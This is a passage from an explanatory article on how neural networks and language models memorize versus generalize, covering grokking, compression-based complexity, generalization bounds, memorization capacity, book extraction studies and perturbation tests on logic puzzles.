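A search program repeats these steps with different step sizes and different cutoffs for the patterns. The smallest acceptable file is the complexity estimate.

### Complexity during grokking

DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. The training sets contained 20 percent of the possible examples for addition and multiplication, and 30 percent for subtraction and division. They trained some networks without regularization, some with weight decay, and some with a new regularizer that combined weight decay with two other techniques.

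The information a weight can hold depends on its range and its precision. Weight decay limits the range, but a small weight can still carry information in its later digits. DeMoss and colleagues therefore designed a new regularizer that adds random noise to the weights at each training step, so that the network can't rely on any detail finer than the noise. It also penalizes weight matrices whose strength is spread over many patterns.

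In the regularized networks, estimated complexity rose while the networks memorized their training examples and fell as they began to succeed on held-out ones. This rise and fall appeared at several tolerances. In the unregularized networks, estimated complexity rose and stayed high, and the networks never succeeded on held-out examples during the experiment. Unlike Nanda and colleagues' progress measures, this procedure needs only the weights and the training data.

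The networks with the new regularizer had the lowest complexity. But the comparison somewhat favors them, because the regularizer penalizes the same matrices that the first compression step handles badly.

The result depends heavily on the compression method. With bzip2 alone, the estimates during training would look flat on the scale of the other graphs, apart from a slight dip around the time of generalization. Rounding without low-rank approximation gave sizes about twice as large as the full method and did not show the rise and fall in the networks with weight decay on addition and subtraction. Someone using only these methods might have concluded that complexity is unrelated to grokking.

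Even the full method didn't compress the networks enough to pass the one-sided test. The settings DeMoss and colleagues list imply 196,608 weights in the main layers of a one-layer network, or about 6.3 million bits at 32 bits each. They report compressing networks 30 to 40 times better than naive methods, which would leave roughly 160,000 to 210,000 bits, about ten times the 17,400 bits in the training answers. The fall in complexity is still evidence that something simpler had replaced the stored answers, but only the held-out accuracy rules out a lookup table.

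### Other measures of complexity

The fall in compressed size might be an artifact of one compression method. In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tracked several measures at once in a 48-layer transformer trained on half of the table for each operation modulo 97.

The main measure sorts each layer's weights into four equal groups by value and cuts the resulting grid into four-by-four blocks. Each block's complexity comes from a table that other researchers made by running huge numbers of very small programs. A pattern counts as simple if many of these programs print it. Because the groups depend only on how the weights rank by value, shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the measure.

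The measure stayed high during memorization, dropped sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and was lowest at 100,000. Other measures based on entropy and matrix rank fell at the same time, and a two-layer network showed the same pattern. When the researchers trained a network on random answers, the measure stayed high. When they shuffled the weights of a network that had learned the rule, the measure returned almost to its starting level, so it reflects how the weights are arranged and not just their values.

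These measures can't be used for the one-sided test, because nobody checked that the network still works when its weights are reduced to four values. Zhang, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare enough optimizers, training schedules and model sizes. Their mathematical model produces a sharp transition, but it includes an explicit penalty on complexity, and they call it a source of hypotheses, not a derivation of how transformers learn. Some details of the paper need caution. For example, it reports that the network has more than 1.5 billion parameters, but the width and depth it lists imply about 150 million.

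### From compressed size to a guarantee

Compressed size can also give a guarantee about new cases. If the n training examples are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ training error + √( (K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n )

where K is the complexity of the trained network and any compressed size can stand in for it. To see why, suppose first that someone chose a model before seeing the data. Its error on n random examples would be unlikely to fall far below its true error. But training chooses the model after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every model that training might have chosen. The proof divides the permitted failure probability δ among all possible models and gives each a share of about 2⁻ᴷ. Simple models get larger shares, which makes the guarantee for them tighter.

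A bound is vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than guessing. With 2,554 examples and no training errors, the right-hand side is below 1 only if K is less than about 5,100 bits. That is under a third of the 17,400 bits needed to list the answers, so the guarantee is harder to get than passing the one-sided test. All the bounds that DeMoss and colleagues calculated were vacuous, which they attribute to large networks and small datasets.

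### Bounds for language models

Language models have much more training data for their size. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 124 million parameters, which take up about 4 billion bits. OpenWebText, a standard collection of web pages, has 9 billion tokens, which take up about 140 billion bits at 15.6 bits each. GPT-2 small has no room for the whole text, so it passes the one-sided test without any compression. But this is weak evidence of rule learning, because a model could save bits just by learning which words are common, and it could still store many passages.

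*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first useful guarantees for these models. The bound requires independent examples, but the tokens in a document depend on one another, so Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues treated each document as one example. This leaves far fewer examples, so the compressed model has to be much smaller too. They started from random weights that a short seed can reproduce and let training change them only through a small set of numbers. They also mixed a little uniform guessing into the predictions, because the bound needs a loss with an upper limit.

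The compressed model's loss was guaranteed to be at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing and a bound of 70.76 for the ordinary model. But its measured loss on new text was much worse than the ordinary model's, at 10.53 bits per token instead of 4.35, and its writing was often ungrammatical. When the researchers shuffled the tokens in each training sequence, the guarantee for predicting the exact next token became vacuous, but the guarantee for the loss did not. The loss bound therefore partly reflects knowledge of which words tend to appear together, in any order.

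In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) proved a bound that counts tokens instead of documents. Because there are far more tokens than documents, the bound can cover larger models, and rounding the weights of an ordinary trained model compresses it enough for the bound to be informative.

| Model | Examples counted | Guaranteed loss (bits per token) | Guessing |
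|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, ordinary training | documents | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small, restricted training | documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small, rounded weights | tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B, two-bit weights | tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B, two-bit weights | tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The token bound covers less than the document bound because it applies only to new continuations of contexts already in the dataset. The researchers argue that most contexts have many plausible continuations, so a model can't do well just by repeating the one it saw. They also calculated the same bound for tables of how often each token follows each short sequence. The best table's bound was 10.5, worse than GPT-2 small's, so GPT-2 small had learned more than the frequencies of single tokens and pairs.

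The guarantee for LLaMA2-70B is weaker than the one for the 7-billion-parameter model because a file of rounded weights grows with the number of weights, whether or not they hold any information. Later bounds improve with scale if the data grows with the model. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models with the best balance of size and data for a given amount of computation. As these models grow, the number of parameters per token stays constant, but the loss varies less and rounding does less damage, so the guarantee becomes tighter. Qiu and colleagues used the requential code, which describes what a student network learns from a teacher rather than the student's weights. For models with the same balance of size and data, the code takes about one bit per parameter. It gives tighter bounds for billion-parameter models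 than rounding to four bits would, even if the rounding did no harm. Among networks with equal loss, the larger ones had shorter codes, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much a network has memorized.

### The local learning coefficient

Rounding shows how precisely a network needs its weights. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, comes from a more general theory of this, the singular learning theory of the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. Let V(ε) be the volume of all weight settings near the trained network whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks,

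V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is the LLC, and m is a whole number that matters much less. When λ is large, the volume shrinks quickly, so the weights have to be precise.

Three networks with two weights each show how λ behaves.

- The loss rises by w₁² + w₂². The acceptable settings form a disk of area πε, so λ = 1.
- The loss rises by w₁² and the other weight has no effect. The settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = 1/2.
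- The loss rises by w₁⁴ and the other weight again has no effect. The strip is wider, with λ = 1/4.

If every weight matters in the ordinary way, as in the disk example, λ is half the number of weights. Neural networks contain a lot of redundancy, so their λ is smaller.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connect λ to two-part codes. Picking out one of eight equal regions takes three bits, and in general a region that fills a share V of the space takes log(1/V) bits. With n training examples, the best tolerance is about 1/n, because the data can't distinguish more finely than that. They prove that some two-part code then needs only

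Rₙ = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

more bits than a code based on the true source of the data. For a million examples, log₂ n is about 20, so the leading term is about 20 bits for the disk and 10 and 5 bits for the two strips.

The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that the model can represent their true source exactly. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language. Because nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large transformer, they estimate it by taking random steps around the trained weights and measuring how far the loss rises on average.

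Researchers compared estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) with compressibility in Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and saved copies from throughout training. For each copy, they found the smallest number of levels to which they could round the weights without raising the loss by more than 0.5. Copies with a higher LLC needed more levels. Over selected stretches of training, a straight-line fit between the LLC and the number of levels explained at least 98 percent of the variation.

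This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both quantities generally rise during training, and plotting the number of levels against training steps gives a similar curve. The straight lines also leave out some of the copies. The theory predicts a straight line for the logarithm of the number of levels, but the reported lines plot the number itself. The two may look alike over a narrow range.

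Results for other compression methods were mixed. With low-rank approximation, compressibility mostly followed the LLC, but in the largest model it leveled off late in training while the LLC kept rising. Removing parts of the attention layers gave curves too irregular to compare. Urdshals and colleagues consider the LLC estimates unrealistic because they are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. The estimates also depend on the sampling settings, so the researchers compare only copies of the same model.

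In most of the Pythia models the LLC rose throughout training, whereas complexity falls in grokking. The rise doesn't mean that the models were memorizing, because the extra complexity could come from further rules, stored facts or both. The total code length for n examples is roughly nL + λ log n, where L is the loss per example and λ is the solution's complexity, so with enough data a more complex solution with a lower loss gives a shorter code. For example, a solution with λ = 1,000 and a loss of 1.99 bits gives a shorter code than one with λ = 100 and a loss of 2.00 bits once there are more than about 1.9 million examples.

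### Which rule, and how many facts

A small compressed size doesn't show which rule a network learned. In the earlier example of training only on sums below 113, a network that learned ordinary addition and one that learned addition modulo 113 could both compress to far fewer bits than the answers take up. If one compressed to a smaller size than the other, it might well be the one that learned the unintended rule.

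A network can have learned a rule even if its minimum size is large. If it has learned the rule for addition and also fits the 192 wrong answers in the corrupted addition sample, most of its minimum size comes from the memorized errors. Similarly, a language model that knows grammar and arithmetic can have a large minimum size because it has also memorized many names and dates.

The loss tolerance is also a problem because it applies to the average over all examples. Suppose a compression method replaced the network that fits the corrupted sample with one that encodes only the rule and allows a 5 percent chance of error. The average loss would rise by about 0.6 bits per question, which is within the tolerance of 1 that DeMoss and colleagues used for their main results. The compressed file would then contain the rule but none of the 192 stored errors, so its size would understate what the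 original network had memorized. The missing 2,400 bits are counted only if one adds the bits needed to correct the compressed network's answers.

This tendency to lose individual facts may be useful. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues trained some GPT-2 models on number sequences generated by short formulas and others on random sequences of the same numbers, then rounded the models' weights more and more coarsely. Accuracy fell much faster on the random sequences than on those with a rule. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues cite similar findings by other researchers that smaller models forget facts before they lose the ability to learn from examples in their input. Each model saw only one kind of sequence, so the experiment doesn't show that compression can separate rules from stored facts within a single network.

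## Counting the bits that language models memorize

A language model can output something from its training data without having memorized it. *How much do language models memorize?*, by Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, gives the example of a sum, which a model may answer correctly without ever having seen it. To count what a model has stored, researchers therefore have to subtract what it could have worked out or guessed.

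### Reproducing training text

The most common test is to give a model the start of a training document and check whether the model continues it word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more training text when they are larger, when the data contain more copies of the text, and when the prompt is longer.

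Researchers call this kind of reproduction "extraction." In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) distinguishes extraction from memorization, which is a fact about the model's weights, because a model can store text that prompts fail to bring out. By the usual standard, a match counts as evidence only if it is at least 50 tokens long (about 37 words), because a shorter match may be a common phrase.

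The test can also mislead. One earlier method searches for a prompt that makes the model output a given text, and counts the text as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used this method to make Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023, output a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The method worked equally well for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, which the model could not have memorized.

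A recommended control for extraction tests is to run the same test on similar text that the model can't have seen. One such comparison used OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of training and 5,000 from after it. Given 50 tokens of a passage, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54 percent of the training passages and about 1.84 percent of the unseen ones. About a quarter of the apparent extraction rate therefore reflects how predictable the text is. When the test required the next 50 tokens instead, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the 0.04 percent came from a match with text that had been in the training data after all.

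### Unintended memorization

Morris and colleagues measure memorization by description length. Let H(x | M) be the number of bits needed to describe a text x to someone who already has the model M. Ideally, this is the length of the shortest program that outputs x with M's help. They compare the trained model with a reference model, which stands in for the true regularity of the data:

unintended memorization of x = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and trained model)

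The first term is the number of bits needed to describe x given general knowledge of the data. The second is the number needed when the trained model is also available. The difference is the information the trained model contains about x in particular. Morris and colleagues count the rest of the model's information about x as generalization.

In practice, they estimate these lengths from probabilities, counting log₂ 1/p(x) bits for a text x that a model gives probability p(x). For the second term, they use whichever of the two models gives x the higher probability. Suppose a passage takes 200 bits under the reference model. If it takes 150 under the trained model, the unintended memorization is 50 bits. If it takes 230 under the trained model, both terms use the reference model's 200 bits, so the unintended memorization is 0.

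For the corrupted addition sample, suppose the reference model applies the rule and gives each answer a 5 percent chance of being wrong. Describing the 3,831 answers with this reference takes about 2,400 bits, mostly for the 192 errors. A network that has the rule and a list of exceptions can reproduce every answer, so its unintended memorization is 2,400 bits. But a lookup table of all 3,831 answers gets the same score. Listing the answers takes 26,100 bits, and the measure would count the other 23,700 as generalization in both cases, even though the table is useless on new questions. The measure gives the amount of information a model holds beyond the rule, but finding out whether it has the rule still requires held-out questions.

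### Capacity in bits per parameter

To find out how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues used data with no rule to learn, as Zhang and colleagues had done with random labels. They generated sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits. No reference model can predict the tokens better than chance, so the first term is fixed at 704 bits. If a trained model can compress a training sequence below 704 bits, it must have stored something about that sequence.

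Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on datasets of increasing size. The models stored the small datasets almost completely. With larger ones, the total number of stored bits stopped rising at a level roughly proportional to the number of parameters, which they take as the model's capacity. It averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters (bfloat16) and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters (float32), so doubling the precision added only 9 percent. Their overall estimate is about 3.6 bits per parameter.

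At that rate, a model with a million parameters can hold about 3.6 million bits, enough to store about 5,100 random sequences. A training set of 20,000 such sequences contains about 14 million bits, so the model could hold only about a quarter of it, an average of 180 bits per sequence.

Other studies have found different values:

| Study | What the network had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
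| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.51 to 3.83 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | The same, each fact seen 100 times | about 1 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) | Random tokens, in weights added to a finished model | 2.00 |
| Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random answers to modular division | 0.785 |

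*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports results from Allen-Zhu and Li showing that the length of training alone can double the estimate of capacity. Measured capacity is therefore the amount a particular training procedure stored, and a better procedure might store more.

Basareh and colleagues question whether capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object, showing each fact up to 40,000 times and searching for good training settings at every size. For 11 datasets of between 45 and 49,920 facts, the width a network needed to recall every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The number of parameters in the network's layer grows with the square of the width, so it rises far more slowly than the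 number of facts.

But this count leaves out the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each entity and relation. In these experiments, the number of embeddings grew with the number of facts. Random facts can't be compressed, so a layer that grows so slowly would eventually be too small to hold them, and the embeddings would have to store most of the information. If the number of entities rises in proportion to the number of facts, the whole network could still hold roughly constant bits per parameter. The result mainly shows that the measured capacity per parameter depends on which parameters one counts.

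### From random tokens to text

Morris and colleagues also trained models on short passages of web text after removing duplicates, using a large model trained on the full dataset as the reference. As they increased the amount of text, unintended memorization rose nearly to the model's capacity, then fell as the model began to generalize. They explain that a model that can't store every passage can lower its loss further only by learning patterns the passages share.

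They call this change "grokking", although it appears between models trained on different amounts of text rather than late in one model's training. The abstract of the 2026 conference version, retitled *How much can language models memorize?*, no longer uses the word.

Song and Ye applied the capacity measure to grokking in the usual sense, the delay between fitting the training questions and answering the held-out ones. They measured this delay in two-layer transformers trained on half of the table for modular division. By their count, the training answers for division modulo 113 contain about 43,300 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to memorize them.

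Networks with capacity well above what the dataset required still learned the held-out answers without a delay, so spare capacity was not enough to cause grokking. Grokking became consistent at larger sizes, close to the point where a network could fit an equal amount of random data in fewer epochs than it needed to learn the rule. The time to memorize depended mainly on the share of capacity that the data would fill. By Song and Ye's fitted formula, filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 epochs, and filling half takes about 3,100. A larger network memorizes the same table faster, so it is more likely to do so before it finds the rule.

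### Extraction and membership on large datasets

In the text experiments, the extraction rate on training passages fell as the dataset grew, until it matched the rate on unseen passages. Morris and colleagues conclude that generalization explains why passages can still be extracted from a model trained on a large deduplicated dataset.

Cooper and colleagues also make comparisons with unseen text, but they dispute this use of them. The unseen passages may include near-copies of training text, which a model could reproduce from memory, and removing exact duplicates leaves these near-copies in place. They also argue that a negative result for one way of prompting and scoring doesn't apply to others. The equal rates are good evidence that this test detected no extra memorization on average, but they can't rule out that the model memorized individual passages.

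A membership test uses a model's loss on a passage to guess whether the passage was in the training data, so the model doesn't have to reproduce anything. Morris and colleagues found that membership tests often worked when extraction failed, and that their success depends on the model's capacity relative to the size of the dataset. They fitted a formula for this relationship to small models. Its predictions for models with 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters were generally within 1.5 points of the measured scores, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The formula implies that the test would do no better than guessing on an average passage from the training data of a typical modern language model, because such models train on so much text for their size.

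### What the reference model hides

The right reference is known exactly for random tokens, but for ordinary text someone has to choose a reference model, and the result depends on that choice. A weak reference needs many bits to encode grammar and common facts, so a trained model that has learned them seems to have memorized the passages. If the reference is strong, it may have memorized some of the same passages itself, and the measure then counts the trained model's memorization of them as generalization.

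Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) illustrate the second problem in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*. They took 10,000 strings that an extraction test had counted as memorized by Pythia-1B and gave them to OLMo-1B, which was trained on a different dataset. OLMo-1B recalled 52.39 percent of them with at least 90 percent accuracy. They conclude that these strings are predictable from context.

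Many of the examples are predictable, such as a list of variables numbered t29, t30, t31 and so on. But they also include a passage from the Bible and a line of web code with a long cryptographic checksum, and both models completed these perfectly. No rule of language predicts a checksum, so both models most likely stored it from copies on the web. With OLMo-1B as the reference, Pythia-1B's unintended memorization of the checksum would be close to zero.

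Using the better of the two models for the second term can also hide memorization. Suppose a small model would need 300 bits for a passage it had never seen and needs 220 after training on it, while the reference needs 200. Training on the passage saved 80 bits, but the score is 0. This effect could explain part of the fall in unintended memorization on large text datasets, because the reference there was a larger model with better general knowledge.

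*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* reports a run in which training an adapter on a large set of random sequences reduced the description length of unseen sequences from 1,068 to about 840 bits. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers train while leaving the original model fixed. The adapter had learned that the tokens were random, which the original model's predictions didn't reflect. But no training sequence's description length fell below 704 bits, the length under uniform guessing, so the measure recorded no memorization and didn't count any partly learned sequences.

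Measuring probability is also only one way to get information out of a model. A model might give a passage a low probability on its own but a high one after the right heading. For random tokens, missing this information can only make the estimate too low, because the first term is fixed. For text, the estimate is again a difference between two upper bounds, so it can be too low or too high.

### Testing whether a continuation is common

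Retraining a model without each passage would avoid the need for a separate reference, but it costs too much for large models. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that needs only the finished model. For a beginning p and a continuation s, they calculate

P(s | p) / P(s)

P(s | p) is the probability of the continuation s after its own beginning p. P(s) is the average probability of s after beginnings drawn at random from the training data, estimated from 5,000 samples. A continuation counts as memorized only if P(s | p) is high enough and the ratio P(s | p) / P(s) exceeds a threshold.

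The name in "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" had a ratio of 3.0, because the model often produces this well-known name in other contexts. The model number in "Corsair Gold AX850" had a ratio of 1,560. In the largest models tested from two families, between 55 and 90 percent of the sequences that an ordinary extraction test would count as memorized failed the new test. The failure rate was highest for four-token names. Even among sequences that occur only once in the training data, about 40 percent failed.

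To validate the ratio, Tiwari and colleagues compared it with counterfactual memorization, the leave-one-out score that *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applied to text to ignore common knowledge. They trained a small model on Wikipedia text, then retrained it 50 times, each time leaving out one chosen sequence. The two scores had a correlation of 0.71, which is good enough for ranking sequences but is based on only 50 of them. The threshold comes from examples of easily predicted text and doesn't guarantee any particular rate of false alarms.

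The ratio also fails on a sum the model has never seen. If the model can add, it gives the answer a high probability after the question and a low probability after most other text. If those probabilities are 1 and 1 in 10,000, the ratio is 10,000, well above the ratio for the model number. The test removes continuations that are common everywhere, but it can't distinguish a stored continuation from one the model worked out from the preceding text.

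### Comparing with the best model that never saw the text

Ghosh and colleagues propose a stricter form of the leave-one-out score, contextual memorization. They train one model with a string s and another without it, and calculate

(lowest loss on s without training on it − current loss on s) / lowest loss on s without training on it

Contextual memorization compares a model's loss on a string it trains on with the lowest loss that a second model, trained without that string, reaches at any point in training. Counterfactual memorization compares the two models at the same epoch. Suppose that after five epochs the loss on the string is 1.5 for the first model and 1.8 for the second, which later reaches a low of 1.4. The counterfactual score at five epochs is 0.17. The contextual score is 0, because the second model eventually gets below 1.5 by learning the rest of the language, and negative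 results count as zero.

They tested 18 models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on ten artificial languages generated by known grammars. To avoid retraining for every string, they usually estimated the lowest loss from an unseen string that was equally common in the language. By the time a model's average loss on unseen strings was lowest, it had memorized nearly all the training strings in a highly varied language and a sizable share in a more repetitive one. The models had therefore memorized some strings by the point where they had learned the language best, which extends Feldman's argument about classifiers to models that generate text.

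The choice of measure could reverse a conclusion. When Ghosh and colleagues increased the training set from 16 to 1,024 strings, contextual memorization fell because the models could predict more of each string from the others. Over the same range, memorization rose under a simpler measure, which counts a string as memorized once its loss drops below a fixed value.

### Which comes first in training

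In an artificial language, researchers can calculate the ideal reference from the grammar. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) used strings of six tokens from a vocabulary of 60. The vocabulary had six categories of ten tokens each, and the grammar allowed the categories to appear in two orders. Uniform guessing needs 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits per string. A model that knows the grammar perfectly but not which strings were in the training data needs 20.93 bits, which is 14.51 fewer. If a model averages below 20.93 bits on the training strings, it has learned something about those particular strings.

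Wang and colleagues trained three transformers on half of the possible combinations of five categories. The sixth category could come before or after the other five. Early in training, the number of bits per string fell together for training and held-out strings, toward the number needed with perfect knowledge of the grammar. The smallest model stayed near that level. In the two larger models, the number later fell below that level for training strings and rose for held-out strings. Late in training, the largest model gave almost every training string in the comparison a higher probability than a typical held-out string. The middle model did so for about 88 percent of them.

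Even memorizing the training set perfectly could save only one more bit per string on average, because the set contained half of the possible strings. The rise on held-out strings is therefore clearer evidence of harmful memorization than the small gain on training strings.

Wang and colleagues attribute to Morris and colleagues the idea that models memorize until they reach capacity and only then generalize, and they present their own results as an alternative. But Wang and colleagues follow one model through training on a fixed dataset, while Morris and colleagues compare models after training on datasets of different sizes. A model could learn the grammar first and memorize later in every run, and still memorize less by the end when the dataset is larger.

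### Whole books in large models

A large model can store long texts even when its average memorization is low. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that memorization varied widely by book and by model. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, two large Meta models, appeared to have memorized most of several books, and some completely. Cooper describes an experiment that extracted the entire first Harry Potter novel, more than 300 pages, almost word for word from Llama 3.1 70B.

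Larger models can memorize much more of the same book. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports a word-for-word extraction rate for *The Great Gatsby* of 1.21 percent with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 20.91 percent with the 70-billion-parameter version. Every version memorized very little of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), which studies commercial models, counts only near-verbatim passages long enough that memorization is by far the most likely explanation.

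Cooper and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 70B had memorized books by comparing them with newer books by the same authors, published after the model's training data ended. They calculated the probability the model gave each 50-token stretch after seeing the 50 tokens before it. They counted a stretch as memorized if its probability was higher than that of any stretch in the newer book, excluding passages that quoted older text. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They found almost no evidence that it had memorized a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*.

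Much of this text would never appear in practice. A stretch at the highest threshold, a probability of 10⁻²¹, would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce with 95 percent confidence. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts, one could extract 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7 percent allowing for small differences.

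These results are compatible with the capacity estimates. If 3.6 bits per parameter also held for a model with 70 billion parameters, its capacity would be about 250 billion bits. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so that capacity would average about a sixtieth of a bit per token. But a novel of 100,000 tokens, at roughly 4 bits per token, needs 400,000 bits, less than a 600,000th of the capacity. The model could therefore store many whole books if it stored very little about most of its other training text. Carlini and colleagues' finding about duplicates suggests that the books it stores are mainly those that appear many times in the data, whole or in quotations.

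## Language models on altered puzzles and on arithmetic

A language model that can memorize whole novels may also have memorized the questions people use to test its reasoning. Many of these questions are on public web pages, and developers train models on text from the web. Researchers call this overlap between test questions and training data contamination. A model can pass a contaminated test by recalling the answers, so its score doesn't show whether it can solve new problems.

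A perturbation test changes a question slightly so that the same rule still solves it but the stored answer is wrong. For example, having stored 60 + 70 = 17 modulo 113 doesn't help a system answer 60 + 71, while a system that adds gets 18. If a model does much better on the original questions than on equally hard altered ones, memorization is a likely reason.

### A puzzle with one word changed

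Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, applied this test to Knights and Knaves puzzles. Everyone on an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which. One of the puzzles has two islanders:

- Oliver says that Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave.
- Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight.

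Jacob's statement is true when the two islanders are of the same type. Suppose Oliver is a knave. If Jacob is a knight, the statement is false, and a knight can't say it. If Jacob is a knave, the statement is true, and a knave can't say it. So Oliver must be a knight, which means his statement is true and Jacob is a knave.

Changing "knave" to "knight" in Oliver's statement makes him say that both of them are knights. The argument about Jacob's statement still shows that Oliver is a knight, so Oliver's statement is true and Jacob is now a knight too. A model that recalled the answer to the original puzzle would get Jacob wrong.

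Xie and colleagues wrote a program that generates and solves such puzzles, then searches for alterations that leave exactly one solution, different from the original. They also changed the wording alone, for example by using unusual names or reordering the statements. These changes don't affect the answer, so a stored answer still works if the model recognizes the puzzle.

Their memorization score, LiMem, combines accuracy with consistency, the share of solved puzzles that the model also solves after the alteration:

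LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency) = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after) / all puzzles

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of those 90 after they are altered, its consistency is 0.6 and its score is 0.36. A model that solves no puzzles scores 0, so a low score is evidence of reasoning only when accuracy is high.

An unreliable solver can also get a positive score without having memorized anything. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of solving any puzzle, altered or not, and its errors are independent. It will solve the original and fail the altered version 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 percent of the time. Unreliability alone can't push the score above 25 percent if both versions are equally hard and the errors are independent. Comparing scores on training puzzles and unseen puzzles helps separate unreliability from memorization.

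### Memorizing and improving together

OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 86 percent of the eight-person puzzles. No other model tested solved more than 11 percent of those, or more than 70 percent of the two-person puzzles.

Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned Meta's Llama3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, meaning they trained the finished models further on a narrow set of examples. They used 1,000 training puzzles for each group size from three to eight people and 200 for two people. One version of the training data contained only questions and answers, and the other also included worked reasoning steps.

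GPT-4o-mini fit nearly all the training puzzles with three or five people. On eight-person training puzzles, memorization scores reached about 50 percent, which is too high to be explained by equal unreliability on the original and altered versions. These scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on unseen ones, and higher when the alteration changed the logic than when it changed only the wording.

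The same training also made the models better at new puzzles, and training on puzzles of one size usually raised accuracy on other sizes. GPT-4o-mini solved almost no eight-person puzzles at first, but after training on the answers to 10,000 of them, with no reasoning steps, it solved 52 percent of unseen ones. Stored answers can't explain this, because there are about 10²⁴ different eight-person puzzles of this type, so an unseen one is very unlikely to match a training puzzle. Guessing can't explain it either, because a random guess among the 256 possible answers is right less than 0.4 percent of the time.

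As training continued, Llama3-8B's memorization score rose even though it failed the altered versions of a smaller share of the puzzles it solved. The score can rise in this case because it also depends on how many puzzles the model solves. For example, a model might first solve 40 of 100 training puzzles and fail the altered versions of 30 of them, then later solve 95 and fail the altered versions of 38. Its score would rise from 0.30 to 0.38, while the share of solved puzzles whose altered versions it failed would fall from 75 to 40 percent.

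Xie and colleagues looked for further signs of reasoning inside Llama3-8B. They fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity on 200 true and 200 false statements about puzzles, and in the middle layers it separated the two groups almost perfectly. But they scored the classifier on the same 400 statements they had fitted it to, which weakens this evidence, because a classifier that uses thousands of internal values can fit that many statements by chance. The classifier did much worse on the model before fine-tuning, though, which suggests that fine-tuning added something.

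In another experiment, they trained Llama3-8B only on wrong answers, and it still improved on unseen puzzles. They suggest that it learned from the roles that were still correct in each wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini improved when at most half the answers to its five-person training puzzles were wrong, but not when all of them were.

None of this shows that the models learned the intended rule. They did not reach full accuracy on unseen puzzles, and Xie and colleagues suggest the models may have learned shortcuts that solve only some puzzles.

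A large drop in accuracy on altered puzzles can wrongly suggest memorization. When the researchers redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers, accuracy fell to nearly zero, and Llama3-8B's memorization score rose to about 80 percent. The redefined puzzles are valid, but they reverse the usual meanings of "knight" and "knave." The models may have applied the right method with the usual definitions, in which case they failed to follow the question rather than relying on stored answers.

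### School problems with new numbers

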